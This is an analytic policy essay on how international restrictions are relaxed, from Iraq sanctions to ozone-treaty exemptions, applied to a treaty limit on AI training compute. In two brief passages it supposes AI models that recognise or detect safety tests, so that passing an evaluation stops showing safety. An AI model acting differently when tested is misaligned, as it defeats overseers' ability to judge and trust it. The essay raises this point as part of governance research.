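In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, set out how the ban would end. Paragraph 22 allowed other countries to buy Iraqi oil again once the Council had approved a compensation fund and agreed that Iraq had completed a list of disarmament steps. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres and its material for nuclear weapons, all under international inspection. The terms for selling goods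 to Iraq were much vaguer. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review those restrictions every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices".

The UN Security Council's sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so they continued until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. Any permanent member could keep them in force by refusing to agree, even if the other fourteen members wanted to lift them. International lawyers call this power a reverse veto. If the sanctions had had an expiry date, any permanent member could have ended them by vetoing their renewal.

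The United States soon added a condition that wasn't on the list. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he didn't want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. This weakened Iraq's incentive to comply, since it could disarm completely and still face sanctions. France and Russia, which had commercial interests in Iraq, pressed for easing them.

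Iraq also gave the Council good reason for doubt by obstructing inspectors for years and ending its cooperation in 1998. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. So a large part of the condition had probably been met for over a decade, but no one outside Iraq could be sure. AI inspectors would have similar trouble showing that a dangerous capability is absent, and a state that wants to keep the limit can always ask for another test.

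With no agreement to lift the sanctions, the Council made exceptions. From December 1996 Iraq could sell some oil and use the money for food, medicine and other civilian goods. But a committee of all fifteen Council members reviewed the contracts, and any member could put a contract on hold. By mid-2002, more than $5 billion worth of goods were on hold. MIRI's later draft might cause similar delays, because the American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse to approve a training run after the limit had gone up.

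In December 1999 the Council offered to suspend the sanctions if inspectors reported that Iraq had cooperated for 120 days. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Each suspension would have lasted 120 days unless the Council renewed it, so a permanent member could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing the renewal. Iraq refused the offer. The disarmament condition never led the Council to end the sanctions. It lifted most of them on 22 May 2003, after the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq and overthrown Saddam Hussein.

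The comparison is imperfect, because Iraq was the target of the sanctions and had no vote on lifting them. Keeping them in place did the United States fairly little harm. In an AI agreement, a government that blocks an increase also holds back its own companies, which should make it more willing to relax the limit when the evidence is good. This protection fails when a state is behind in AI and gains more from restraining its rival than it loses by waiting, or when it has no large AI companies to hold back.

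In 1991, the Council could have avoided the problem by giving the sanctions a fixed term, or by including a provision in the resolution that let some number of members end them without a veto. In May 2000, it limited its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to twelve months. A voting rule for ending restrictions is much easier to agree on at the start, before each government knows whether it will want to keep them.

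### Banning mining until there are rules for judging it

The governments that banned mining in Antarctica set part of the condition for relaxing the ban in advance. In 1988, after six years of talks, governments completed a convention that would have regulated mining there. Australia and France announced the next year that they wouldn't ratify it, and it never took effect. The Madrid Protocol of October 1991 replaced it with a ban, in Article 7, on all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

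Under Article 25, the ban continues unless a binding legal regime on mining is in force, and that regime must include an agreed way of determining whether mining would be acceptable and, if so, under what conditions. The protocol doesn't specify how much environmental damage is acceptable or who should judge it. But governments can't use this route to declare mining safe or trade away the ban without first setting up a way to evaluate mining.

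The ban on Antarctic mining may become slightly easier to change in 2048, but it does not expire then, although many accounts say it does. Until then, an amendment needs the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the states that take decisions under the Antarctic Treaty. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any consultative party can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, as long as this includes three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, or 20 of them. The amendment then takes effect only after three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all 26 of the original group, so any one of those 26 can still block an amendment after 2048.

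The protocol also limits how long a state can usefully hold out. If an amendment that the conference has adopted isn't in force three years later, any party may leave on two years' notice. The United States would not sign without an exit like this. A government that wanted to block mining forever would have to consider that the others could be mining without any rules about five years after the vote.

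For AI, the equivalent clause would keep the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP until the signatories had a binding system for evaluating larger training runs. This would be easier to write in the first treaty than a full set of safety standards, and it would rule out an increase based only on a diplomatic bargain. The clause wouldn't prevent deadlock. The whaling countries also had to wait for an inspection scheme, and the talks on it gave their opponents another opportunity to refuse. If the evaluation system needs everyone's approval, a state that opposes any increase can prevent one by objecting to each draft of the system.

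The ban on mining in Antarctica has held so far, but it hasn't been seriously tested, because mining there would be extremely expensive and no government gives up much by waiting. Companies would give up a great deal under a compute limit, and they would ask to relax it long before fifty years had passed.

### What agreement is good for

The strongest reason to make the signatories decide is that they have to comply. Finke assumes that no signatory can physically stop another's AI development. If so, outvoting a major AI power achieves little, because that power can then leave or cheat. Japan accepted a three-quarters rule when it joined the Commission, but left after decades of losing votes under it. A state that has agreed to a standard also finds it harder to call that standard illegitimate when a rival meets it.

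Negotiation also produces information. The other members learned more about how Britain would vote from its statements in 1979 and 1981 than they could have from any study of whale numbers. A body of experts working alone might never have learned that methods of killing mattered so much. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise learn that one government cares mostly about engineered viruses and another about unemployment, and then write a condition for each. The information is less reliable if governments exaggerate to improve their bargaining position, but negotiators can at least compare a government's early demands with its later ones. Albright's statement was damaging because everyone could check it against paragraph 22.

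The main drawback is deadlock. In the model of five states whose risk estimates halve every year, unanimity raised the limit three years later than a majority vote would have. But the model assumes that evidence eventually persuades everyone. Whaling catch limits are still zero 36 years after the review deadline, and the Iraq sanctions lasted more than twelve years. In both cases the restrictions continued by default, and enough governments to block a change wanted something the written condition didn't mention.

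Governments can sometimes break a deadlock by trading concessions. The whaling compromise of 2010 offered opponents of whaling a smaller catch and whaling countries official acceptance, and both might have been better off. Morishita thinks it failed partly because opposing whaling does most governments no harm at home, while compromising would have been politically risky. In AI, China might accept a higher limit if the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports. Such a deal could win over a state that no safety evidence would persuade, but it could just as easily win over one with good reason to refuse. The limit would then rise because of a bargain over chips, without new evidence that larger models were safe.

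The timing of the trade therefore matters. If the United States offers China chips for signing a treaty with demanding conditions, both sides make concessions to establish a test that neither has yet passed or failed. Once the results are in, the same offer would be an inducement for China to overlook them.

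## What happens when a created body decides alone?

Whaling countries and Iraq both found that meeting a written condition didn't end a restriction, because the governments with votes could always ask for something else. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving the final decision to a created body. If its experts found that the condition for raising the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP had been met, the limit would rise even if the United States or China disagreed. Even the draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't go this far, since either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

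In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) use "delegation" for any case in which states jointly authorise an international body to decide or act. This includes a conference at which the states themselves vote, or a panel that only gives advice, like those under the ozone treaties. They also quote a narrower definition from Hawkins and colleagues (2006), a "conditional grant of authority" from a principal to an agent acting on its behalf. Because the grant is conditional, a body that decides alone can lose its authority if its founders dislike the results.

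States often delegate to outside bodies, but they rarely delegate a power like deciding when a security restriction ends. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) finds that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most commonly dispute settlement. States delegate to outside bodies more when an agreement has many dissimilar members and when enforcement and uncertainty are problems, all of which would apply to AI. But a tribunal that settles a dispute has much less power than a body that decides when to lift a security restriction. *The Myth of International Delegation* (Guzman and Landsidle, 2008) argues that meaningful delegations of sovereignty are extremely rare and that states limit them carefully.

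### Expertise, speed and blame

In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) doubts that politicians delegate decisions because they lack expertise. Politicians write very detailed tax laws, and governments routinely hire specialists for other subjects. Diplomats can't judge whether an alignment method works, but the United States and China could each hire alignment researchers and keep the decision for themselves. A shared body would add more if it had information that neither government could get alone. Bradley and Kelley give the example of Interpol, which pools what national police forces know about drugs and human trafficking. An AI body could similarly compare American and Chinese models if both governments let it test them.

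A created body could also act faster. Better algorithms could effectively loosen a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP about ninefold during two years of negotiation, but a body with its own authority could adjust the limit every few months. Majone adds that agreement becomes harder as rules become more specific, because specific rules reveal who will bear the burden. Governments might agree in a week that models must be "safe" and then argue for years about which test a particular company's model has to pass.

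Majone also discusses the theory that politicians delegate to avoid blame. A minister who would never vote for an increase, for fear of being blamed for a disaster, might be glad to let a panel decide. But the panel's members would then have the same fear. They might be less cautious than the minister if they have secure jobs and don't face an election, though the treaty would have to provide that job security.

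### Binding governments against temptation

Majone thinks the main reason for delegating today is to make promises credible. The standard example is a central bank. A government that promises low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. If workers and companies expect this, they push up wages and prices in advance, so the promise can fail even if the government meant it. People are more likely to believe the promise if the government lets officials who don't need votes set interest rates.

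The same problem affects investment in electricity and water. Once a company has built its network, politicians can hold its prices below cost, and a company that expects this won't build enough. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some historians think the purpose was to stop cities from holding prices down this way. A country that shuts down its large AI data centres when it signs a treaty is in a similar position, because it has made its sacrifice first and depends on others not to change the terms.

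Majone's closest example to an AI agreement is about pollution. Suppose several European countries agree to fine industrial polluters heavily, but each decides when to prosecute. Each is tempted to go easy on its own companies, and none can easily tell whether the others are using their discretion properly. Giving the European Commission some of that power makes their promise more believable.

If neither the United States nor China can instruct the body that decides when to relax restrictions, lobbying the other signatories achieves nothing, and both governments have less reason to prepare for a sudden relaxation. If signatories relaxed restrictions by majority vote, China might fear that the United States would persuade enough allies to support relaxation before the safety tests were convincing. The United States might fear that China would win over the same governments with offers of investment.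 Each would then keep chips and engineers ready, and the other would see this as confirming its fears.

This argument is weaker when both governments must agree to an increase, since either can already block it. But a veto doesn't help if both are tempted at once. During a recession in both countries, for example, they might agree to an increase that the evidence didn't support.

A created body can also prevent a state from refusing to relax restrictions after the condition has been met. Secretary of State Albright's statement that disarmament wouldn't end the sanctions on Iraq would have mattered much less if an independent body had controlled the decision. Companies and governments would have more reason to pay for safety research if they knew that a rival couldn't refuse to relax the restrictions afterwards.

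To make a promise credible, governments have to appoint people who will disagree with them. People normally delegate to someone with similar views, which political scientists call the ally principle. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, points out that solving a credibility problem means breaking this principle. A central banker with exactly the same goals as the government would also cut rates before an election. Rasmusen (1998), in *A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts*, suggests thinking of independent central bankers and judges as trustees, who administer rules for others' benefit, rather than as agents. The beneficiaries of an AI agreement would include people in countries that never signed it.

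In practice, governments seem reluctant to give trustees full discretion. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of European legislation to test Majone's account of why governments delegate to the Commission. Franchino was surprised to find that legal constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency.

The comparison with central banks has two further weaknesses. The first is that an AI body's results would be harder to judge than a central bank's, which show up in monthly inflation figures. Majone regards accountability by results as one of the main sources of legitimacy for unelected bodies. If an AI body kept the limit for too long, nobody would see the medicines that companies might have developed, and if it raised the limit too early, the first clear result might be a catastrophe.

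A national central bank is also easier to correct than a body created by treaty. Tucker (2020) describes an independent monetary authority as acting within a mandate that the legislature can withdraw or rewrite. Germany's Bundesbank was famously independent, but a parliamentary majority could have changed the law behind it. The European Central Bank rests on a treaty, so with minor exceptions its status can change only if every member state consents. An AI body created by treaty would be just as hard to change unless the drafters provided an easier way. The signatories would avoid deadlock over the limit itself, but they could still deadlock over whether to take the decision back from the body.

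### What would the experts be asked?

Finke considers a council of AI safety experts appointed by the signatories. It would meet regularly, and any relaxation would need its approval. The broadest question he would give it is how extinction risk with the agreement compares to the risk without it. As printed, his rule would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it in place. This must be a slip, because lowering the risk that much is a reason to keep the agreement.

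Suppose the council puts the risk at 3% without the agreement and 2.5% with it. Two governments could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the difference is substantial. One might say that half a percentage point amounts to about 40 million expected deaths, and the other that it is smaller than the error in the estimate. Finke thinks signatories might also reject the council's answer because their priorities or level of caution differ from the council's. He thinks states would see letting the council decide alone as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join.

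Whoever chose the council's members would also considerably influence its estimate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

Finke's alternative is to ask narrower questions. The signatories could list technical problems that researchers must solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One candidate is building AI with provable guarantees. Finke describes a research agenda by Tegmark and Omohundro in which researchers would extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and attach a proof that the code meets a safety requirement. A Chinese mathematician could check an American proof without trusting the person who wrote it, so the council would have little discretion.

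The drawback is that the signatories would have to choose the right problems years in advance. Finke says none of the conditions he sketches would be sufficient alone. If researchers solved everything on the list but the council's members still thought larger models were dangerous, the council would have to approve the increase anyway.

### Drift, capture and refusal

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore argue that many international organisations use power in ways their founders neither intended nor expected. Much of this power comes from expertise and from people's respect for impersonal rules, which let an organisation define the terms others use. For example, the UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee affects thousands of lives. Officials at several organisations have argued that "security" should cover economic and environmental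 threats as well as invading armies, which gives them grounds to intervene in more of what governments do.

An AI body could drift in this way without anyone acting in bad faith. If the treaty requires its staff to judge whether larger training runs are "safe", they might first consider only rogue AI, then add job losses and later political manipulation, with a good argument each time. Eventually they might raise the limit only if AI caused no serious social problems. The body could also become too lax. Barnett and Finnemore warn that bureaucracies can become obsessed with their own rules at the expense of their mission. Staff who had spent years refining one set of tests might keep treating a pass as proof of safety after models had learned to recognise the tests.

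A body whose work depends on the restrictions might prolong them, though Barnett and Finnemore doubt that officials always want bigger organisations and note that many NATO officials opposed NATO's expansion. AI inspectors would keep their jobs if the limit were raised to 10²⁵ FLOP, because inspections would continue. Ending the agreement would eliminate those jobs, so the signatories have more reason to keep that decision for themselves.

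Capture may be a more serious danger. Few people are qualified to judge an alignment method, and many of them have worked for AI companies or campaigned against them. A lobbyist could concentrate on a dozen experts instead of having to persuade 33 governments. Governments apply pressure too. Majone notes that many European commissioners are politicians who will return to careers at home, so they find national pressure hard to resist. He also reports that the first head of Britain's water pollution regulator resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile company near his constituency.

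States may refuse to accept a body that decides alone. Bradley and Kelley think that states give up the most when they delegate decisions about security, and that how much a state gives up depends on what it would have done otherwise. The Dominican Republic gives up almost nothing by accepting nuclear inspections, because it wouldn't have built a bomb, but Iran gives up a great deal. Similarly, a country without large AI companies gives up little by letting experts set the compute limit. The United States and China would give up the most, and an agreement without them would achieve little.

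Disobedience is also more useful to a state that thinks the body is too cautious, since it can secretly train a larger model. A state that thinks the body is reckless can hold back its own companies, but this does nothing about its rivals' models. To do more, it would have to leave the agreement or threaten the other members, so a state worried about recklessness has more to fear from giving up its veto.

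### Ending a health emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides when to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and when to end it. The Director-General has to seek advice from a committee of outside experts but doesn't have to follow it, and no government has a veto.

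In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in countries where it had been rare. It met again on 21 July and couldn't agree. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said nine members were against a declaration and six in favour. He declared an emergency on 23 July, which a majority vote of the committee would have blocked. He ended the emergency in May 2023, this time on the committee's advice, and declared a new one in August 2024 when another strain spread.

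The COVID-19 emergency lasted from 30 January 2020 to 5 May 2023. In January 2023 the committee thought the pandemic was probably at a turning point but advised Tedros to keep the emergency in force. He ended it the day after the committee's next meeting. By his own account, the disease had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week. Ending the emergency meant that COVID-19, though still dangerous, had become a lasting health problem that countries should manage along with others. An AI body might face a similar choice, since the risk from larger models may never reach zero.

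States could tolerate this much discretion because the decision binds them to very little. A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore. England ended its remaining domestic legal restrictions in February 2022, and China abandoned most of its own that December, while the international emergency was still in force. A compute limit would hardly constrain states if they could drop it whenever they liked, so an AI body would need much more authority than the WHO has.

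Even this limited authority has been controversial. President Trump accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic and failing to show independence from its members' political influence. He began a withdrawal in 2020, which President Biden reversed, and ordered another in January 2025. The notice period ended a year later, and the WHO lost its largest funder. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too. Neither exit was mainly about who ends emergencies, but the American complaint shows that a created body can lose a major power that believes a rival controls it.

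Most members have kept the arrangement and extended it. In 2024 they agreed that the Director-General could also declare a more serious "pandemic emergency", though the United States rejected the change. The pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025 states that the WHO can't order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. Members were willing to let an official judge how serious an outbreak is as long as they kept control of the response.

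### Loosening the rules on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, American biologists faced a question closer to the AI one. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, and some feared that the altered bacteria could spread disease. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, to set up a committee. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and required laboratory precautions for the rest that grew stricter with the estimated risk.

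The NIH loosened the guidelines in several steps as evidence came in. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria used in most experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Researchers then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them in a maximum-containment laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

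The committee was national and advisory. It recommended changes, and the director of the NIH decided whether to make them. The rules bound only institutions that took NIH money, although companies generally followed them voluntarily. The committee never had to persuade a rival government, and most of the researchers affected wanted the rules loosened. Critics worried that the NIH was regulating work it paid for. In 1978 the government enlarged the committee and gave more seats to people from outside science. The loosening continued after that, so it probably didn't happen only because scientists were approving their own work.

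The mouse experiment would be hard to repeat with AI. Researchers could create the bacteria they were worried about and study them in a sealed laboratory, but a compute limit forbids training the models whose safety is in question. An AI body would therefore need the power to permit a single larger training run in a guarded facility. It would also have to allow for the possibility that a model might detect that it is being tested.

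The recombinant DNA committee also outlasted its original job. As the risks of laboratory work came to seem smaller, it began reviewing experiments in human gene therapy. The director of the NIH proposed abolishing it in 1996, but it survived with reduced powers, and the NIH did not change its role and name until 2019. If negotiators want a body to close when its work is done, the treaty should set a date for reviewing whether the body is still needed.

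### Holding the body to its task

The simplest way to control a created body is to ask it a narrow question. Bradley and Kelley observe that a precise mandate usually leaves a body less room to follow its own views. The UN Security Council has so much power partly because its mandate refers to a "threat to the peace", which can mean almost anything. But a body that may only judge whether an alignment method works would have to approve larger models if the method worked, even after learning that they could design a deadly virus.

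Requiring the body to publish its reasons takes away less of its independence. Majone considers this the simplest and most effective way to make regulators accountable, because it lets courts, other experts and the public check their work. He cites a complaint that English law in the 1990s encouraged regulators not to explain their decisions, because unexplained decisions gave courts little to review. An AI body would have to keep some details of companies' models secret, and its members could come under more pressure if their individual reasoning were public. Even so, a government that has to accept a decision it dislikes will want to know the reasons for it.

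Appointment rules can make a body more or less independent of the states that created it. Members have less reason to please anyone if they serve long terms that can't be renewed. If the United States and China each had to approve every member, neither could fill the body with allies, but either could keep seats empty by withholding approval. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. To reduce this risk, the treaty could let members stay until their successors take office.

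Governments have similar leverage through funding. Bradley and Kelley recall that the United States withheld UN dues in the 1990s to force reforms. Iran and the United States set aside funds for the tribunal they created for claims against each other, so that it could work as independently as possible.

The power to recall a body's head protects against incompetence, but states can also use it to punish unwelcome decisions. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States led the campaign against him, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which could have led to inspections there while Washington was considering war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful,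 but he didn't return to the post. The head of an AI body would be safer if the treaty listed the grounds for removal and let a court judge whether they were met before any dismissal.

Finally, the signatories could keep the power to override particular decisions. Majone argues that overriding should be hard enough to keep the body independent, but not so hard that people stop seeing it as legitimate. The earlier example of five states shows how much the number of states needed for an override matters. The states put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 8% and 20%, every estimate halves each year, and each state accepts any risk below 2%. Suppose a created body uses the same threshold, and a set number of states can overrule its decision to raise or keep the limit.

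| States needed to overrule the body | Limit rises if the body puts the risk at 1% | Limit rises if the body puts the risk at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Four | Now | Year 3 |
| Five | Now | Year 4 |
| No override | Now | Year 5 |

If three states can overrule the body, its opinion makes no difference, because the limit rises whenever a majority wants it to. Requiring four states gives the body influence and shortens the longest delay from five years to three. However, it does not stop a body that is too willing to raise the limit, since only three states object to an immediate increase. The treaty could therefore require fewer states to block an increase than to force one, though this would again favour delay.

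An agreement can discourage overrides through the procedure it requires, as well as through the number of votes. In Germany, the economics minister can approve a merger that the competition authority has forbidden, but must first obtain the opinion of a second independent commission and then overrule the authority openly. Majone says ministers rarely do this. Under a similar procedure, even three governments might hesitate to overrule an AI body, because each would have to explain publicly why it had rejected the experts' finding.

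## How did the ozone treaties divide the decision?

Under the ozone treaties, expert panels assess the evidence and make recommendations, and then the signatory governments decide. Finke bases his proposal on the first of these treaties, the Vienna Ozone Convention of 1985. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 may be a more useful precedent, because its signatories have had to decide many times whether to relax their own bans.

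### Research first, limits later

In the mid-1970s, scientists discovered that some manufactured chemicals could destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation. With less ozone, more people get skin cancer and cataracts. Scientists mainly suspected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1985 governments still disagreed about how serious the damage would be and whether to cut production.

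The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* committed its parties mainly to research. Article 3 lists the subjects, including the chemistry of the ozone layer, the effects on health and possible substitutes. Article 2 requires parties to control an activity only "should it be found" that the activity has or is likely to have harmful effects. It doesn't say who makes that finding, and the convention sets no amounts or dates for these controls. Article 8 leaves those to later protocols, which the parties can adopt at a meeting after six months' notice of the text.

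In May 1985, two months after the convention, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Governments signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987, only two and a half years after the convention and before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic losses. The protocol required developed states to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the signatories decided to end production altogether.

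The ozone precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants to settle terms later, but governments moved faster then because of bad news, and they were adding restrictions. It's hard to think of a discovery that would make relaxing a compute limit as urgent.

### How the signatories adjust a limit

Under the Montreal Protocol, states can change how much of a chemical they may produce without writing a new treaty. Article 6 covers the expert reports, and UNEP's *Article 2*, the current text from the UN Environment Programme, covers the decision. The procedure has four steps:

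1. At least every four years, panels of experts report on the science, the effects on health and the environment, and the technical and economic options.
2. The signatories use these reports to decide whether to change the controls. The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting.
3. The signatories try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of the states voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing states voting and a majority of the developed ones.
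4. The change normally binds every signatory six months after official notification.

Lawyers call a change of this kind an adjustment. No parliament has to ratify it, and a state that voted against it can't opt out, whereas members of the whaling commission could. The signatories adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, which took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting they adopted an amendment to add more chemicals. It needed ratification, didn't enter into force until August 1992, and bound only the states that accepted it.

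The protocol also separates small changes from large ones more clearly than either MIRI draft does. Signatories can adjust the amount and timing of controls on a listed chemical, but adding a chemical to the lists or removing one requires an amendment. In an AI agreement, a modest increase in the training limit could be an adjustment, while abolishing the limit would need ratification. Drafters would also have to cap the size of a single adjustment, so that nobody could effectively abolish the limit by raising it too high for any developer to reach.

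Article 2 doesn't rule out adjustments that loosen the controls, but the signatories have mostly used adjustments to tighten them. The fast procedure's success is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work for relaxing a limit.

### Asking for an exemption

The protocol's signatories relax its bans mainly through exemptions. They may allow some production of a banned chemical for uses they agree are essential, and for years they did so for asthma inhalers that used CFCs. The pesticide methyl bromide has a separate "critical-use" exemption, which has caused much more trouble.

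Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. In 1997 the signatories adjusted the protocol to require developed states to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for critical uses. At the same meeting they adopted UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, which defines a critical use. A state applying for an exemption must determine that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the user has no feasible alternative. Users must also have reduced their use as far as they can, existing stocks must be too small to meet the need, and someone must be working on alternatives.

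The state sends its application to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which has a committee of methyl bromide specialists. The committee recommends an amount, and the signatories decide. The panel reviews all the criteria except market disruption, which each state judges for itself. An AI agreement could divide the work the same way, with experts judging whether a safety method works and each government judging how badly its economy needs larger models.

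### Methyl bromide in 2005

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited applications from American users in May 2002. In February 2003 the United States asked the other signatories for about 10,000 tonnes to cover sixteen uses in 2005, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). All applicants together asked for 15,838 tonnes, and the panel recommended 13,158, or 83%, according to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004). Down To Earth (2004) reported that the signatories granted over 12,500 tonnes in March 2004.

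| Methyl bromide for 2005 (tonnes) | All applicants | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the first round | 15,838 | About 10,000 |
| Recommended by the panel | 13,158 | 8,942 |
| Granted in March 2004 | Over 12,500 | 8,942 |

The magazine may have counted differently from the panel, since the signatories kept the panel's figures and added an amount for Spain. The United States could produce or import 7,659 tonnes of its share and had to take the other 1,283 tonnes from stocks.

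The panel's figures were less certain than they look. For 47 applications, totalling 10,514 tonnes, the committee could not determine why the alternatives were unsuitable, but accepted the applicants' claim that they were. It put these applications in a separate category, "noted". The signatories told it to sort them again into "recommended", "not recommended" and "unable to assess". It then recommended 44 of them in whole or in part, for a total of 8,511 tonnes, almost two-thirds of all the tonnage it recommended. Applicants may have supplied better evidence in the meantime. But a panel on AI safety would often be unable to tell whether a condition had been met, and governments waiting for an answer would put similar pressure on it.

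More than six years after the signatories wrote the criteria, the committee was still asking them what "economic feasibility" meant and how much effort to find alternatives was "appropriate". It also had to recommend many exemptions because national or local rules prohibited the alternatives, so a state's own laws could help it qualify for one.

The signatories deadlocked when they met in November 2003. The United States wanted exemptions lasting several years, while the panel warned that approving more than one year at a time might discourage farmers from switching. Some participants wanted to cap exemptions at 30% of past use. Others said that too little flexibility could block consensus. After two informal consultations, the signatories met again in Montreal in March 2004 and compromised on one-year exemptions using the panel's figures.

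The default probably helped, because the ban would take effect in January 2005 whether or not the signatories agreed on exemptions, which gave the applicants a deadline. Each exemption expired at the end of its year, so opponents could accept a generous amount for 2005 knowing they would vote again on 2006.

### Pressure on the experts

At the March meeting, a representative of California's strawberry growers complained that the panel's recommendation was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Jonathan Banks, the committee's co-chair, found the argument strong and agreed with the request. The European Community's representative objected that the panel had a set procedure and shouldn't change its figures whenever someone asked. Banks then said he hadn't meant to endorse the number, and that the committee couldn't revise a recommendation in the middle of a meeting. The signatories referred the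 request to the committee's next session, which began two days after the March meeting ended.

Spain also wanted more methyl bromide for its strawberries. The panel had invited Spain to provide further information, but the signatories granted the extra amount instead of sending the request back to the committee. Governments can still bypass the experts even where fixed procedures can protect those experts from lobbyists.

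Later in 2004 the signatories added over 2,600 tonnes for 2005, according to Down To Earth. This brought the total to over 15,100 tonnes, close to what states had requested in the first round, although some of the increase was for new requests.

These exemptions made other states less willing to accept tighter limits. Several developing countries pointed out that their farmers were giving up methyl bromide early while competitors in rich countries kept using it. They refused to agree to further cuts until they knew how large the exemptions would be, and the signatories put off the decision. An AI agreement could face a similar problem if American companies received exemptions for large training runs while other signatories' companies stayed under the limit.

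Over the following two decades, the exemptions almost disappeared. For 2025, the signatories approved only 2.85 tonnes, for Canadian growers of young strawberry plants (UNEP, *Decision XXXVI/8*). In June 2025, Canada cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting (*Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, 2025). So a ban can survive large exemptions, at least when users find alternatives and have to justify their needs every year.

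In an emergency, UNEP's *Decision IX/7* also allows a state to use up to 20 tonnes without prior approval. The state must first notify the secretariat, and the panel reviews the case afterwards. That limit was about 0.2% of what the United States received for 2005. A comparable rule for AI would be much riskier, because a single training run could produce a dangerous model.

### Experts with ties to industry

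In 2004 the methyl bromide committee had 35 members and two co-chairs, one each from a developing and a developed country. The people who know whether a substitute works often make it, sell it or use it, so excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave few experts.

The signatories rely mostly on disclosure. Under guidelines they adopted in 2012, members have to declare interests that could affect their judgement and should stay out of work in which they have a conflict. In UNEP's *Disclosure of Interest Declaration* (2026), Ian Porter, a co-chair of the methyl bromide committee and a professor at La Trobe University in Australia, reports that he has led research on alternatives to methyl bromide. An expert like this may be biased even without ties to industry, since researchers can overrate what they have spent years developing.

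A biased panel member can also do less damage because the panel can only recommend. But the signatories have power over the panel's membership too. In 2004, participants in the consultations called for a timetable to reconstitute the methyl bromide committee, partly to improve how it handled applications. Governments could use the same power to replace experts whose answers they disliked.

Disclosure would probably work less well for AI. Companies that sell methyl bromide and companies that sell substitutes have opposing interests in whether the panel finds a workable substitute, so their experts can correct each other. The leading AI companies may disagree about safety, but most would profit from a higher limit. An AI panel could question their employees without letting them vote, and would need enough members from universities and government institutes to check the answers.

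### NRDC v. EPA

Even if experts and governments agree on the terms for relaxing a restriction, each government still has to carry them out at home. In December 2004, EPA issued a rule allowing the full 7,659 tonnes of new production and imports. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the United States had used the permission while ignoring its conditions.

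The signatories had agreed that states should take existing stocks into account. The evidence suggested that the American stockpile was at least as large as the country's entire exemption for 2005, but EPA wouldn't disclose its size. EPA also let users without an exemption draw on the stockpile. It replied that it had stayed within the agreed amounts and that the rest of the signatories' decisions only encouraged certain actions.

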